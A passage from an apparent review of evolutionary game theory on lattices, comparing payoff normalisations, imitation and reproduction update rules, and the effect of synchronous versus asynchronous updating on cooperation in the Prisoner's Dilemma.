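- Defectors advance from the corners of their clusters. A corner defector touches five cooperators and earns 5T, and it must beat cooperators who are surrounded by cooperators and earn 8. This requires T > 8/5, whatever the value of S.

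In the weak form, both movements occur when the temptation is between 1.6 and about 1.667. At S = −0.05, the upper limit drops to about 1.617. At S = −1/15, it reaches 1.6 and no temptation allows both. If P is set to a positive value ε instead, as Nowak does, the range closes at ε = 1/16. If players also play against themselves, as in the 1992 model, the range in the weak form is wider, from 1.8 to 2, and closes only at S = −0.2. So "small" here means a loss of less than about a fifteenth of the reward without self-play, or a fifth with it.

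If players copy with some noise, every payoff difference affects the chance of copying, so modellers have to test whether a small change in payoffs matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) did so in *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation*, where players surrounded by defectors either move to another place on the lattice or replace a link to a defector with a link to someone else. The researchers kept S at 0 and set P to 0.05 and 0.10, which gives a Prisoner's Dilemma, and to −0.05 and −0.10, which gives a snowdrift game. The results were very similar in all four cases. When every player reacted by moving away, cooperators died out even in the snowdrift games, although they would have survived as a minority in a well-mixed population.

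Zhang and colleagues therefore used P = 0 for the rest of their work, while noting that the weak form can behave differently from the strict game in other models. Their model may be unusually insensitive to P and S, because these payoffs matter only in games that involve a defector, and its cooperators end up playing mostly with each other as long as enough players cut links instead of moving. Szolnoki and colleagues also say that their main findings hold when S is below zero. Each of these checks applies only to one model and the values tried.

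### Away from the border

A result that survives a small change in S may fail after a larger one. The weak form cannot show where this happens, because all its games have S = 0. On the eight-neighbour lattice, cooperators advance across a straight border when T < 5/3 + S, so the highest temptation at which they can advance falls by as much as S does. Hauert uses this condition as a rough boundary for where cooperation persists in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and finds in simulations across the payoff plane that it fits less well when copying is partly random.

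| Games | Highest temptation at which cooperators advance |
| --- | --- |
| Weak form, S = 0 | 1.67 |
| Donation games, S = 1 − T | 1.33 |
| Games with S = −0.5 | 1.17 |
| Games with S = −2/3 or lower | None above 1 |

The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 have a normalised S of −0.5 and a temptation of 2, far above the limit of 1.17. A researcher who knew only the weak form's limit of 1.67 would expect cooperators to advance in a donation game with a temptation of 1.5, but they cannot.

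Barnett likewise says that some positive values of P preserve the advantage cooperators get from playing with neighbours, but that this advantage disappears beyond a limit. Some choices of three payoffs rule out the advantage whatever the fourth is. If R = 1, S = 0 and P = 0.4, for example, a front-row defector now earns 3T + 2, which is more than the cooperator's 5 for every temptation above 1, so cooperators cannot advance across a straight border in any Prisoner's Dilemma with those three payoffs.

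Alfaro and Sanjuán call the weak form a boundary game and consider it a poor representation of the Prisoner's Dilemma in general, because a player loses nothing by being exploited. They think the donation game is more suitable, since it also has a single parameter. They still use the weak form to reproduce Nowak and May's results and measure how chaotic the patterns are. They run two copies of the lattice that initially differ in one player and count how many players differ later. When T is between 1.8 and 2, the two copies end up about as different as two random arrangements with the same share of cooperators.

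The donation game would probably not have produced Nowak and May's chaotic patterns. With self-play, defectors advance from corners when T is above 1.8, and cooperators advance across straight boundaries when T is below 2 + S. In a donation game S = 1 − T, so cooperators advance only when T is below 1.5, and the two movements never occur at the same T. The chaos therefore seems to depend on the game being close to the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game.

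Cooperation itself can survive further inside the Prisoner's Dilemma. Schweitzer and colleagues simulated a four-neighbour lattice of 1,600 players with payoffs of T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 0.5 and S = 0. These normalise to T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, which is a donation game with r = 0.2. Half the players cooperated at the start, and everyone copied their highest-scoring neighbour. Cooperators first shrank to a few small clusters, then spread to become the majority. This was a single run, but it shows that cooperators on a lattice can do well even when they lose as much by being exploited as they would gain by exploiting others.

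## How the update rules turn payoffs into changes of strategy

An update rule specifies which player may change strategy, whose scores count, and how likely a change is. Most rules can apply to everyone at once or to one player at a time.

A small example shows how the rules differ. In the weak form with temptation b = 1.5, suppose a defector has four neighbours, one who cooperates and three who defect. The defector scores 1.5, all from the cooperator. The cooperator's other three neighbours all cooperate, so it scores 3. The three defecting neighbours score 0, 0 and 1.5. In the formulas below, π_i is the score of the player who may change strategy (here the defector, with 1.5), and π_j is the score of a neighbour j.

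### Copying neighbours who did better

Under imitate-the-best, a player copies its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour's score is above its own. In the example, the cooperator has the highest score, so the defector is certain to switch. The rule describes players who can see every neighbour's score and always act on it.

Proportional imitation needs less information. A player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with probability

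p = (π_j − π_i)/Φ if π_j > π_i, and 0 otherwise.

The constant Φ keeps the copying probability p between 0 and 1. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) set Φ to the larger of the two players' degrees multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Here Φ is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The defector picks the cooperator with probability 1/4 and then copies it with probability (3 − 1.5)/6 = 1/4, so its chance of switching is 1/16, or 0.0625.

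This rule comes from work on social learning in physics and economics. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) credit Dirk Helbing with first showing that imitation of this kind produces the replicator equation in a large population. Karl Schlag later named the rule and proved that it is optimal for players with certain limits on their information. It suits people who occasionally compare payoffs with one acquaintance and are more likely to change strategy when they have more to gain.

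In the multiple-neighbour version, a player makes the same comparison with all its neighbours at once. It keeps its strategy with probability

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k),

where p₁ to p_k are the copying probabilities for its k neighbours. If it does change, it is more likely to copy a neighbour with a larger p. Only the cooperator did better than the defector in the example, so the defector switches with probability 0.25. This is four times the chance under ordinary proportional imitation, because the defector no longer has to pick the cooperator by luck.

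### Copying with noise

Under the Fermi rule, a player also picks one neighbour at random, but it copies with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp[−β(π_j − π_i)]).

If the two scores are equal, p is 1/2. It is higher when the neighbour scored more and lower when the neighbour scored less, but it never reaches zero, so players sometimes copy a neighbour who did worse. The selection strength β determines how steeply p changes with the difference in scores. At β = 1, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.82 if it picks that neighbour, so its overall chance of switching is about 0.20. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect and the chance is 0.125. As β grows, the chance approaches 0.25 because the player becomes almost certain to copy any higher-scoring neighbour it picks.

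The formula comes from the Fermi distribution in statistical physics, where β is the inverse of temperature. Physicists often write K for 1/β and call it noise. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, chose the rule partly because it suited their method of approximating the lattice by small clusters of players. They used the weak form with four neighbours and self-play. Cooperators died out at b = 1.85 when K was 0.1, and at b = 1.66 when K was 0.5, so a critical temptation found with the Fermi rule holds only for the level of noise used.

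The noise can represent mistakes, or influences on success that the model leaves out. *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008) gives a biological interpretation, in which the game is one of many factors in an individual's fitness.

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, use a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve, so players copy with probability 1/2 plus a term proportional to the difference in scores. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) points out that the Fermi rule approaches this linear rule when selection is weak. For small β, the Fermi probability is close to 1/2 + β(π_j − π_i)/4. With the example's difference of 1.5, both formulas give 0.537 at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 the Fermi rule gives 0.82 and the linear rule gives 0.875.

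### Competing to fill a place

In biological models, strategies spread through reproduction rather than through individuals comparing payoffs. In the Moran process, a standard model of a population of fixed size, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. This process is commonly adapted to networks in two ways.

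In death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, define fitness as

F = 1 − w + wπ,

where w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the game matters. If F_C is the total fitness of the cooperating neighbours and F_D that of the defecting ones, a cooperator fills the place with probability

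F_C/(F_C + F_D).

With w = 1, fitness equals payoff and the probability in the example is 3/(3 + 1.5), or about 0.67. With w = 0.1 it is 0.30, not much above the 0.25 that a purely random choice would give. Without the constant 1 − w, neighbours who score 0 could never reproduce, and the formula would divide by zero if they all scored 0.

The player who died has no say in the outcome, so its own score of 1.5 does not count. If the player instead survives and weighs its own strategy alongside its neighbours', the denominator must include its own fitness. For a defector the chance of switching becomes

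F_C/(F_C + F_D + F_i),

which is 3/6 = 0.5 in the example. Ohtsuki and colleagues call this imitation updating and show that it is the same as death-birth updating with every player counted among its own neighbours. The names are not consistent across the literature. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues use "Death-Birth" for a rule that includes the player's own score. They also subtract a constant from all scores when S is negative, since a negative score cannot serve as a probability.

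Imitate-the-best is an extreme case of the same idea. Szabó and Fáth describe a family of rules, used by Nowak and others in 1994, that raise every score to a power m before calculating the probabilities. With the player's own score included, the defector's chance of switching is

3^m/(3^m + 2 × 1.5^m).

This is 0.5 for m = 1, 0.67 for m = 2 and 0.998 for m = 10, so a higher power gives the top scorer more weight.

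Under birth-death updating, a player from anywhere in the population first reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces one of the parent's neighbours at random. The chance that a cooperator replaces the example's defector therefore depends on everyone else's scores too. In a population of N players with an average score of 2, and fitness equal to payoff, the cooperator reproduces with probability 3/(2N) in each step. Its offspring replaces the defector a quarter of the time, so the chance is 0.375/N. Under death-birth updating, the defector dies with probability 1/N and a cooperator replaces it two thirds of the time, so the chance is 0.67/N.

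If the defector is replaced under birth-death updating, a cooperator takes its place with probability 3/4.5, as under death-birth updating. But death-birth updating replaces all players equally often, while birth-death updating replaces players with successful neighbors more often than players with unsuccessful ones.

In *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) classify death-birth and birth-death updating as genetic rules, and imitation and best response as cultural rules. The distinction matters mathematically only if players differ, for example if some give up less payoff when they help others. Offspring can inherit this trait along with the strategy, but an imitator copies only the strategy.

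### Choosing the best reply

Economists often use myopic best response, in which a player works out what each strategy would earn against its neighbours' current strategies and adopts the better one, rather than copying a neighbour. The rule is myopic because the player ignores how its neighbours might react. The defector in the example earns 1.5 by defecting and would earn 1 by cooperating, so its chance of switching is 0. The cooperator's score of 3 is irrelevant, because the defector could not earn 3 in its own position.

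Best response requires players to know the payoffs and their neighbours' strategies, but not their neighbours' scores. It can also introduce a strategy that nobody nearby is using, whereas copying can never bring back a strategy that has died out.

The logit rule is a noisy version. If u_C and u_D are what the player would earn from each strategy, it cooperates with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β(u_C − u_D)]).

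The logit rule uses the same curve as the Fermi rule, but the player compares its own two options instead of comparing itself with a neighbour. At β = 1, the defector in the example would switch with probability 0.38, nearly twice its chance under the Fermi rule. Szabó and Fáth show that in many games the logit rule is equivalent to Glauber dynamics, which physicists developed to model how magnetic spins flip.

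### The rules side by side

The table sorts the rules by whom a player consults, whether it can copy a strategy that did worse, and whether the rule involves chance. The last two columns give the probability that the defector switches when its turn comes. In the last column, two of the cooperator's other neighbours defect, so the cooperator scores only 1, less than the defector.

| Rule | Neighbours consulted | Can copy a worse scorer | Chance enters | Switches if the cooperator scores 3 | Switches if the cooperator scores 1 |
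| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate-the-best | All | No | No | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional imitation | One | No | Yes | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Multiple-neighbour version | All | No | Yes | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | One | Yes | Yes | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Death-birth, w = 1 | All | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Imitation with own score, w = 1 | All | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Birth-death | None | Yes | Yes | Depends on the whole population | Depends on the whole population |
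| Best response | All, but only their strategies | Does not copy | No | 0 | 0 |

Death-birth updating gives the less successful cooperator a 40% chance of taking the dead defector's place because the defector's payoff of 1.5 no longer counts and two of the cooperator's three rivals scored zero.

Whether players can copy a worse scorer also affects how a simulation ends. Under the first three rules in the table, a mixed pattern is permanent if no player has a neighbour with a different strategy and a higher score. If players can always copy a worse scorer, no mixed pattern is permanent, and in a finite population one strategy eventually takes over by chance. Szabó and Fáth note that the time this takes grows very rapidly with population size. The "long-run" share of cooperators in a simulation with noise is therefore their share in a very long-lasting but temporary state.

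### Why the rules largely agree in well-mixed populations

In a large well-mixed population, all cooperators have the same average payoff, U_C, and all defectors have the same average payoff, U_D. The payoff difference is therefore the same between any cooperator and any defector, so it matters little whom a player compares payoffs with.

Suppose that a share x of players cooperate and that one player at a time compares itself with a random other. The chance that a defector meets a cooperator in this way is x(1 − x), and so is the chance that a cooperator meets a defector. Under proportional imitation only the lower scorer switches, and x changes at the rate

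x(1 − x)(U_C − U_D)/Φ.

This is the replicator equation on a slower clock. Under the Fermi rule players switch in both directions, and the net rate is

x(1 − x) tanh[β(U_C − U_D)/2].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same sign as the payoff difference, so the share of cooperators rises and falls in the same circumstances as before. Under the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, the rate is

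x(1 − x)(U_C − U_D)/U,

where U is the population's average payoff. In all three cases, cooperators die out in the Prisoner's Dilemma and settle at the same share in the snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, they need the same starting share to spread. The rules differ only in speed.

Traulsen and colleagues simulated the Moran process and their linear rule in a population of 200, using a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Defectors started as a tenth of the population and took over under both rules, but faster under the Moran process. By their formulas, selection under the Moran process is about 1.6 times as strong as under the linear rule at the start and 2.7 times as strong near the end. The ratio rises because the average payoff, which is in the denominator of the Moran formula, falls as defectors spread.

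Even without a network, the update rules do not always give the same result. If all players can see the whole population and imitate the best player at the same time, everyone adopts whichever strategy has the higher payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this only makes defection take over faster, but in the snowdrift game the population overshoots the stable mixture and ends up with a single strategy. The logit rule also differs from copying, because mistakes keep reintroducing the worse strategy.

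Differences in how fast strategies change can affect the outcome when two populations play against each other. Traulsen and colleagues study the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which males choose whether to be faithful and females choose how long a courtship to demand, and each side's best choice keeps changing in response to the other's. Finite populations drift away from the balanced mixture of strategies under the linear rule, but towards it under the Moran process if they are large enough. Each population's speed depends on its own average payoff, so no single rescaling of time can make the two rules match.

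### Why they part ways on networks

On a network, players with the same strategy can have very different scores. The defectors in the example score from 0 to 1.5, and the cooperator scores 3 or 1 depending on neighbours that the defector never meets. Whether cooperation appears to do better therefore depends on which scores a player compares. Roca and colleagues therefore argue in their review that differences between rules may not matter in a well-mixed population but become crucial once the population has structure.

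The most important difference is whether a cooperator competes with the defectors who exploit it. In the example, when the defector compares itself with the cooperator, the defector's score of 1.5 comes entirely from that cooperator. Under death-birth updating, this score is not counted, and the cooperator competes with the defector's other three neighbours, who may not have exploited it.

Ohtsuki and colleagues use the donation game to explain why this affects who wins. When selection is weak, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than a defector has. Under death-birth updating, the two compete for an empty place between them, so the cooperator receives help from one more neighbour. This can make up for the cost of helping if the benefit is large enough. Under birth-death updating, the comparison is between a cooperator and a defector that are next to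 each other, so the defector also receives help from the cooperator. Both then receive the same amount of help, but only the cooperator bears the cost of helping, so selection always favours defectors.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, find that under weak selection the Fermi rule leads to the same behaviour as birth-death updating. The two rules have different origins, but neighbours compete directly with each other under both.

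Cooperators can benefit when fitness decides a contest among the neighbours of one place, but not when it decides a contest across the whole population, whichever of birth and death comes first. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also considers versions of the two biological rules in which fitness affects who dies instead of who reproduces. If a random player reproduces and its less fit neighbours are more likely to die, the condition for a strategy to succeed under weak selection is the same as for death-birth updating. If less fit players anywhere in the population are more likely to die, and a random neighbour then fills the place, the condition is the same as for birth-death updating.

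Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, put several of these rules into one formula. A player consults s randomly chosen neighbours and gives a weight θ to its own fitness. It copies neighbour j with probability

(1 − θ)F_j/[(1 − θ)F_s + θsF_i],

where F_s is the total fitness of the neighbours it consults. If it consults all k neighbours and θ is 0, this is death-birth updating. If it consults all of them and θ is 1/(k + 1), its own score counts as much as each neighbour's, as in imitation updating. With one neighbour, θ = 1/2 and fitness that grows exponentially with payoff, the formula becomes the Fermi rule.

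If the defector in the example consults all four neighbours and fitness equals payoff, it switches with probability 0.67 at θ = 0, 0.50 at θ = 0.2 and 0.29 at θ = 0.5. A larger θ makes both cooperators and defectors less likely to switch, so these numbers alone do not show that it harms cooperation. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues find that a larger θ does harm cooperation in the donation game under weak selection. Cooperators do best when players ignore their own scores. When players do consider their own scores, cooperators do better if players consult more neighbours.

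## Copying the best neighbour on a lattice, and the dispute over timing

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square lattice and had each one play the weak form with its eight neighbours and with itself. After each round, all players revised their strategies at once, using imitate-the-best. These rules involve no chance, so the starting pattern and the temptation b determine everything that follows. Cooperators survived over a wide range of b. A year later, two critics showed that in one of the most striking cases cooperation disappeared when players revised one at a time.

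### The patterns at different temptations

Burovski, Malyutin and Shchur (2018), in *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices*, repeated the experiment with opposite edges of the lattice joined and 10% of players cooperating at the start. When b is below 1, cooperators always win. When b is between 1 and 9/5, the lattice settles into a nearly static web of thin lines of defectors among the cooperators. Some parts of the web pulse. When b is above 3/2, for example, a straight line of defectors one cell thick widens to three cells, shrinks back in the next round and repeats the cycle.

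When the temptation parameter is between 9/5 and 2, the pattern keeps changing. Burovski and colleagues let a pattern form on a lattice of 900 players, then counted how many players changed strategy over 10,000 rounds. In the ranges they measured below 9/5, at most 233 did. Between 9/5 and 2, all 900 changed, on average about once every four rounds. The share of cooperators still stays close to 0.32 from most starting patterns.

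Nowak and May also started a lattice of 99 by 99 players with a single defector at the centre. When b is between 9/5 and 2, this defector produces a sequence of symmetrical, carpet-like patterns. The symmetry lasts because the rules treat every direction alike. Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, calls the growing pattern a fractal, meaning that similar structures recur at different scales. Alfaro and Sanjuán disagree, because on a lattice of 999 by 999 players they found clusters of roughly equal size instead.

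Alfaro and Sanjuán found that defectors take over from a random start when b is above 2. A compact block of cooperators can still survive among defectors up to b = 3, but above that value defectors win from any start that includes both strategies.

### Why the outcome changes in jumps

Under imitate-the-best, only the ranking of scores matters. In Nowak and May's model, a cooperator scores a whole number from 1 to 9 and a defector scores b times a whole number from 0 to 8, so raising b has no effect until b passes a ratio of two such numbers.

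One such ratio is 9/5, above which defectors advance from the corners of their clusters. The next is 2, so a lattice with the same starting pattern evolves identically at b = 1.81 and b = 1.99. Burovski and colleagues list 18 possible thresholds between 1 and 3, 13 of them below 2. In Alfaro and Sanjuán's simulations, the share of cooperators changes at nearly all of these 13.

The same kind of comparison gives the limit for a straight border. Without self-play, each cooperator in the front row scores 5 + 3S and each defector opposite scores 3T, so cooperators advance when 5 + 3S > 3T, which is equivalent to T − S < 5/3.

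Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, find that this line separates full cooperation from full defection in their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the weak form, the condition is b < 5/3. In the donation game, where b is the benefit and c the cost of helping, a front-row cooperator receives help from five neighbours and helps eight, so it scores 5b − 8c. The defector opposite receives help from three and scores 3b. Cooperators advance if 5b − 8c > 3b, or b/c > 4, which corresponds to a normalised temptation below 4/3.

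### Playing against oneself

Self-play gives every cooperator an extra point, which changes the condition for a straight border to T − S < 2. In the donation game, the benefit then only has to exceed three times the cost. The table shows how self-play shifts the main thresholds in the weak form.

| Event | Without self-play | With self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lone defector converts the cooperators around it | 8b > 8, so b > 1 | 8b > 9, so b > 9/8 |
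| A line of defectors one cell thick widens | 6b > 8, so b > 4/3 | 6b > 9, so b > 3/2 |
| Defectors advance from the corners of a large square cluster | 5b > 8, so b > 8/5 | 5b > 9, so b > 9/5 |
| Cooperators advance across a straight border | 3b < 5, so b < 5/3 | 3b < 6, so b < 2 |
| A three-by-three block of cooperators survives among defectors | 3b < 8, so b < 8/3 | 3b < 9, so b < 3 |

The constantly shifting patterns occur when b is between the thresholds in the third and fourth rows. This range is three times as wide with self-play as without it. Nowak's simulations without self-play show the narrower range. At b = 1.55, cooperators still dominate, with a static network of defectors among them. At b = 1.65, the pattern keeps changing and about 30% of players cooperate. At b = 1.70, most players defect, and the remaining cooperators form a few static clusters.

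Whether self-play makes sense depends on what a cell represents. *Robustness and fragility* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) quotes the biologists Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli, who wrote in 1996 that it is natural to leave self-play out if each cell holds one individual. If a cell holds a whole population with the same strategy, its members also play each other, so including self-play may be more natural.

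The constant movement also depends on the shape of the lattice. With four neighbours and no self-play, Nowak found constant movement when b is between 4/3 and 3/2. Burovski and colleagues tried a triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours and also plays against itself, and found mostly static patterns at every b.

### One player at a time

Under synchronous updating, all players revise their strategies at once, as in Nowak and May's model. Under asynchronous updating, only some players revise at a time. In the most extreme form only one does, and the next player responds to the changed lattice.

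Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, argued that synchronous updating could produce patterns with no counterpart in real societies. People act at different times, on information that may be imperfect or out of date, and no global clock coordinates when they reconsider. They accepted that seasons can synchronise reproduction in some organisms, but thought most social settings have nothing similar.

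They repeated the experiment with 99 by 99 players and a single defector at the centre, keeping the payoffs, the self-play and the rule of copying the best neighbour. With synchronous updating, they obtained the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May after 217 generations. They then divided time into steps so short that at most one player revised in each, while each player still revised once per generation on average. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. Other starting patterns led to the same result, as long as they contained at least one defector.

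The paper does not give a value for b, but the symmetrical pattern occurs when b is between 9/5 and 2. Asynchronous updating doesn't change which ratios matter, so the paper's result applies throughout that range, but not necessarily at lower values of b.

A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows why timing matters in this range. At b = 1.85 with self-play, a front-row cooperator scores 6 and the defector opposite scores 5.55. If all the front-row defectors switch at once, the border moves forward by one row and remains straight. But if only one switches, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and score 4 × 1.85 = 7.4. The best-scoring cooperator next to the new cooperator scores only 7, so the new cooperator goes back to defecting at its next turn. Switching one at a time therefore stops cooperators from advancing steadily along straight borders,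 while defectors can still advance from corners.

When b is below 7/4, the defectors beside the newcomer score less than 7. The newcomer then remains a cooperator, and those defectors switch to cooperation too. This suggests that cooperators can also spread under asynchronous updating if the temptation is low enough.

Huberman and Glance also tested whether delays could justify synchronous updating, since people often react to old information. They kept the updating asynchronous but had players compare earlier scores. Longer delays led to more cooperation in the long run. Cooperation therefore did not strictly require a global clock, although Huberman and Glance noted that a model with delays can still behave quite differently from a synchronous one.

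### The reply

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied in the same journal that their essential results also hold when players interact in continuous time. According to Saif and Gade's *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), Nowak and colleagues examined the whole range of b instead of one case. The two kinds of updating gave similar results at some values of b and different results between 1.8 and 2. Nowak and colleagues therefore confirmed Huberman and Glance's observation but disputed how much it implied about cooperation in general.

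In an example from Nowak's book, with b = 1.59 and no self-play, a three-by-three block of cooperators spreads through a world of defectors even though players revise their strategies one at a time. On a long straight border, a lone new cooperator would not last at this temptation, because the defectors beside it would score 6.36 and the best-scoring cooperator next to it only 6. But on a small block, the defectors beside a new cooperator touch fewer cooperators and score less, so the block can grow.

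The reply also dealt with two other simplifications in the 1992 model, one of which was the regular grid. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May scattered the players at random in two or three dimensions and still found that cooperators could survive. Nowak's book describes a version on a flat surface, in which two players are neighbours if they are within a set distance of each other. Cooperators survive up to certain values of this distance, but their share depends on the starting pattern. The patterns are also more static than on a square lattice, and Nowak knew of no game that produced spatial chaos on an irregular grid.

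The other simplification was that the highest scorer always wins. The reply made winning partly random, so a higher score only made a strategy more likely to be copied. Cooperation survived this change as well. *More Spatial Games*, a longer paper by the same three authors from the same year, also reports that a strategy can decline steadily towards extinction even while its average payoff is higher. This is possible on a lattice because players compare themselves with their neighbours, not with the average.

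Grilo and Correia (2008), in *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, point out that the 1994 results are mostly pictures of the lattice, which show that cooperators survive but make it hard to measure how much the timing changes their share.

The two sides also disagreed about which kind of updating is more realistic. According to Saif and Gade, Nowak and his co-authors argued that separate generations suit many species, because these species interact for a period and then reproduce. Grilo and Correia consider both extremes artificial. Updating one player at a time assumes that decisions are instantaneous, never coincide and immediately become known to everyone else. Later researchers therefore tried intermediate cases.

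### How much synchrony is needed

Saif and Gade let each player revise with probability p in each round. At p = 1 everyone revises at once, while at very small p players revise almost one at a time. They used b = 1.83 with self-play, and 70% of players cooperated at the start. On a lattice of 60 by 60 players, defectors took over unless p was at least about 0.9. Just below this value, the two strategies coexisted for a very long time before cooperation collapsed. Just above it, cooperators survived, and their long-run share jumped from zero instead of rising gradually.

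This agrees fairly well with work by Arijit Mukherji and colleagues. According to *Robustness and fragility*, they found in 1996 that cooperation disappears in this setting if as few as about 15% of players fail to revise in step with the others. Nowak and May's shifting patterns therefore require nearly everyone to revise together. However, Saif and Gade varied b from 1 to 2 and found that p determined whether cooperators and defectors coexisted or everyone defected only when b was between 1.8 and 2.

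### Where timing matters

Grilo and Correia make a wider comparison in *Network Regularity and the Influence of Asynchronism on the Evolution of Cooperation*, varying S between −1 and 1 and T between 0 and 2. They placed 10,000 players, who did not play against themselves, on several networks. They started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, and averaged the long-run share of cooperators over all the games of each type. The table shows their results for players who copy the best neighbour.

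| Network | Game | All at once | One at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lattice, eight neighbours | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Lattice, eight neighbours | Snowdrift game | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Lattice, four neighbours | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Lattice, four neighbours | Snowdrift game | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Eight-neighbour lattice with 5% of links rewired at random | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.18 | 0.18 |
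| Clustered scale-free network | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.08 | 0.64 |

On the eight-neighbour lattice, updating one player at a time reduces average cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only slightly. It eliminates cooperation entirely in some games, as Huberman and Glance found, but not in most of them. On scale-free networks, it raises average cooperation, and the change is much larger. The last row is for players who add up the payoffs from all their games, which gives those with many neighbours much higher scores.

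Where asynchronous updating harms cooperation on lattices, Grilo and Correia attribute the harm to the regular arrangement of players. On an eight-neighbour lattice, clusters of cooperators often grow across straight borders, and asynchronous updating makes these borders irregular. For example, with S = −0.05 and T = 1.35, synchronous updating produces a single large cluster of cooperators with thin lines of defectors through it, while asynchronous updating leaves many small clusters separated by defectors. On a four-neighbour lattice, straight borders often stay still and clusters grow mainly where their borders are irregular. Asynchronous updating can then help or harm cooperation, depending on how soon the borders become straight.

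The payoff form matters too. Without self-play, a lone newcomer on a straight border has behind it a cooperator with six cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones, who scores 6 + 2S. A defector beside the newcomer scores 4T. The newcomer therefore remains a cooperator only if

2T − S < 3.

In the weak form this means b < 3/2, which is stricter than the limit of 5/3 when the whole row switches together. In the donation game, the cooperator scores 6b − 8c and the defector 4b, so the condition is again b/c > 4. The timing of revisions therefore changes the threshold for a straight border in the weak form but not in the donation game.

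The copying rule also affects how much timing matters. Grilo and Correia (2008) varied the share of players who revise together and measured how much the level of cooperation changed, summed over temptations from 1 to 2. The total was about 0.31 for imitate-the-best and 0.014 for proportional imitation. Roca and colleagues report that on lattices timing matters only for imitate-the-best, whereas Grilo and Correia found that it also matters under noisier rules, where players sometimes copy worse scorers.

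Researchers have also disagreed about how to read the overall evidence. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) credits David Newth and David Cornforth with showing that asynchronous updating can produce forms of cooperation not seen in the synchronous model. Grilo and Correia cite Newth and Cornforth for finding that synchronous updating supports more cooperators. These findings are compatible, since new forms of cooperation can appear even if fewer players cooperate overall.

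### Small random errors

*Robustness and fragility* tests Nowak and May's result at b = 1.85 on a lattice of 81 by 81 players. In one test, players occasionally choose a strategy at random instead of copying the best neighbour. When the chance of a random choice is 4%, the share of cooperators falls from about 32% to about 15%. At 5%, it falls to about 3%, and nearly all of the remaining cooperation comes from the random choices.

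Errors favour defectors because an isolated defector can spread, unlike an isolated cooperator. At this temptation, a player who defects by mistake among cooperators scores 8 × 1.85 = 14.8, and all its neighbours copy it. A player who cooperates by mistake among defectors scores 1 from self-play, while each of its neighbours scores 1.85 by exploiting it.

In the chapter, each of three other changes alone also prevents cooperation from emerging at b = 1.85: removing self-play, updating players one at a time, and raising P from 0 to 0.1. With P = 0.1, a front-row defector scores 6.15 instead of 5.55, while the cooperator opposite scores 6, so cooperators can no longer advance across a straight border.

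At b = 1.3, however, cooperation survives even with all three changes together and a 5% chance of a random choice. If 25% of players cooperate at the start, more than half cooperate in the long run. Cooperation on the lattice is therefore much more robust at low temptations than in the range that made the 1992 model famous.

Departures from imitate-the-best can even help cooperators. Roca and colleagues had players usually copy their best neighbour but sometimes use proportional imitation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1 on an eight-neighbour lattice of 10,000 players, either rule alone led to full defection, but a wide range of mixtures led to almost full cooperation.

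In this game T − S is 1.8, so cooperation cannot advance across a straight border when players copy their best neighbour. Players who use proportional imitation make the border uneven. In some places, a cooperator with six cooperating neighbours then scores 4.6, while a nearby defector with four scores 4.4. Defectors who copy their best neighbour begin to cooperate, and cooperation spreads along the border.

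The condition for this spread is again 2T − S < 3. It is easier to meet than T − S < 5/3 only when S is below −1/3. In the weak form, where S is 0, it is harder to meet, so a study limited to that form would probably not show the benefit.

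## Testing the update rules across the whole range of games

The weak form and the donation game each cover only one line through the payoff plane, so a study of either may miss games in which a lattice has the opposite effect. Two large simulation studies avoid this by varying S and T independently, and they test the full range of games under several update rules. Both find that lattices help cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma most when players copy their best neighbour, but they differ on how much lattices help under other rules.

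### Hauert's survey

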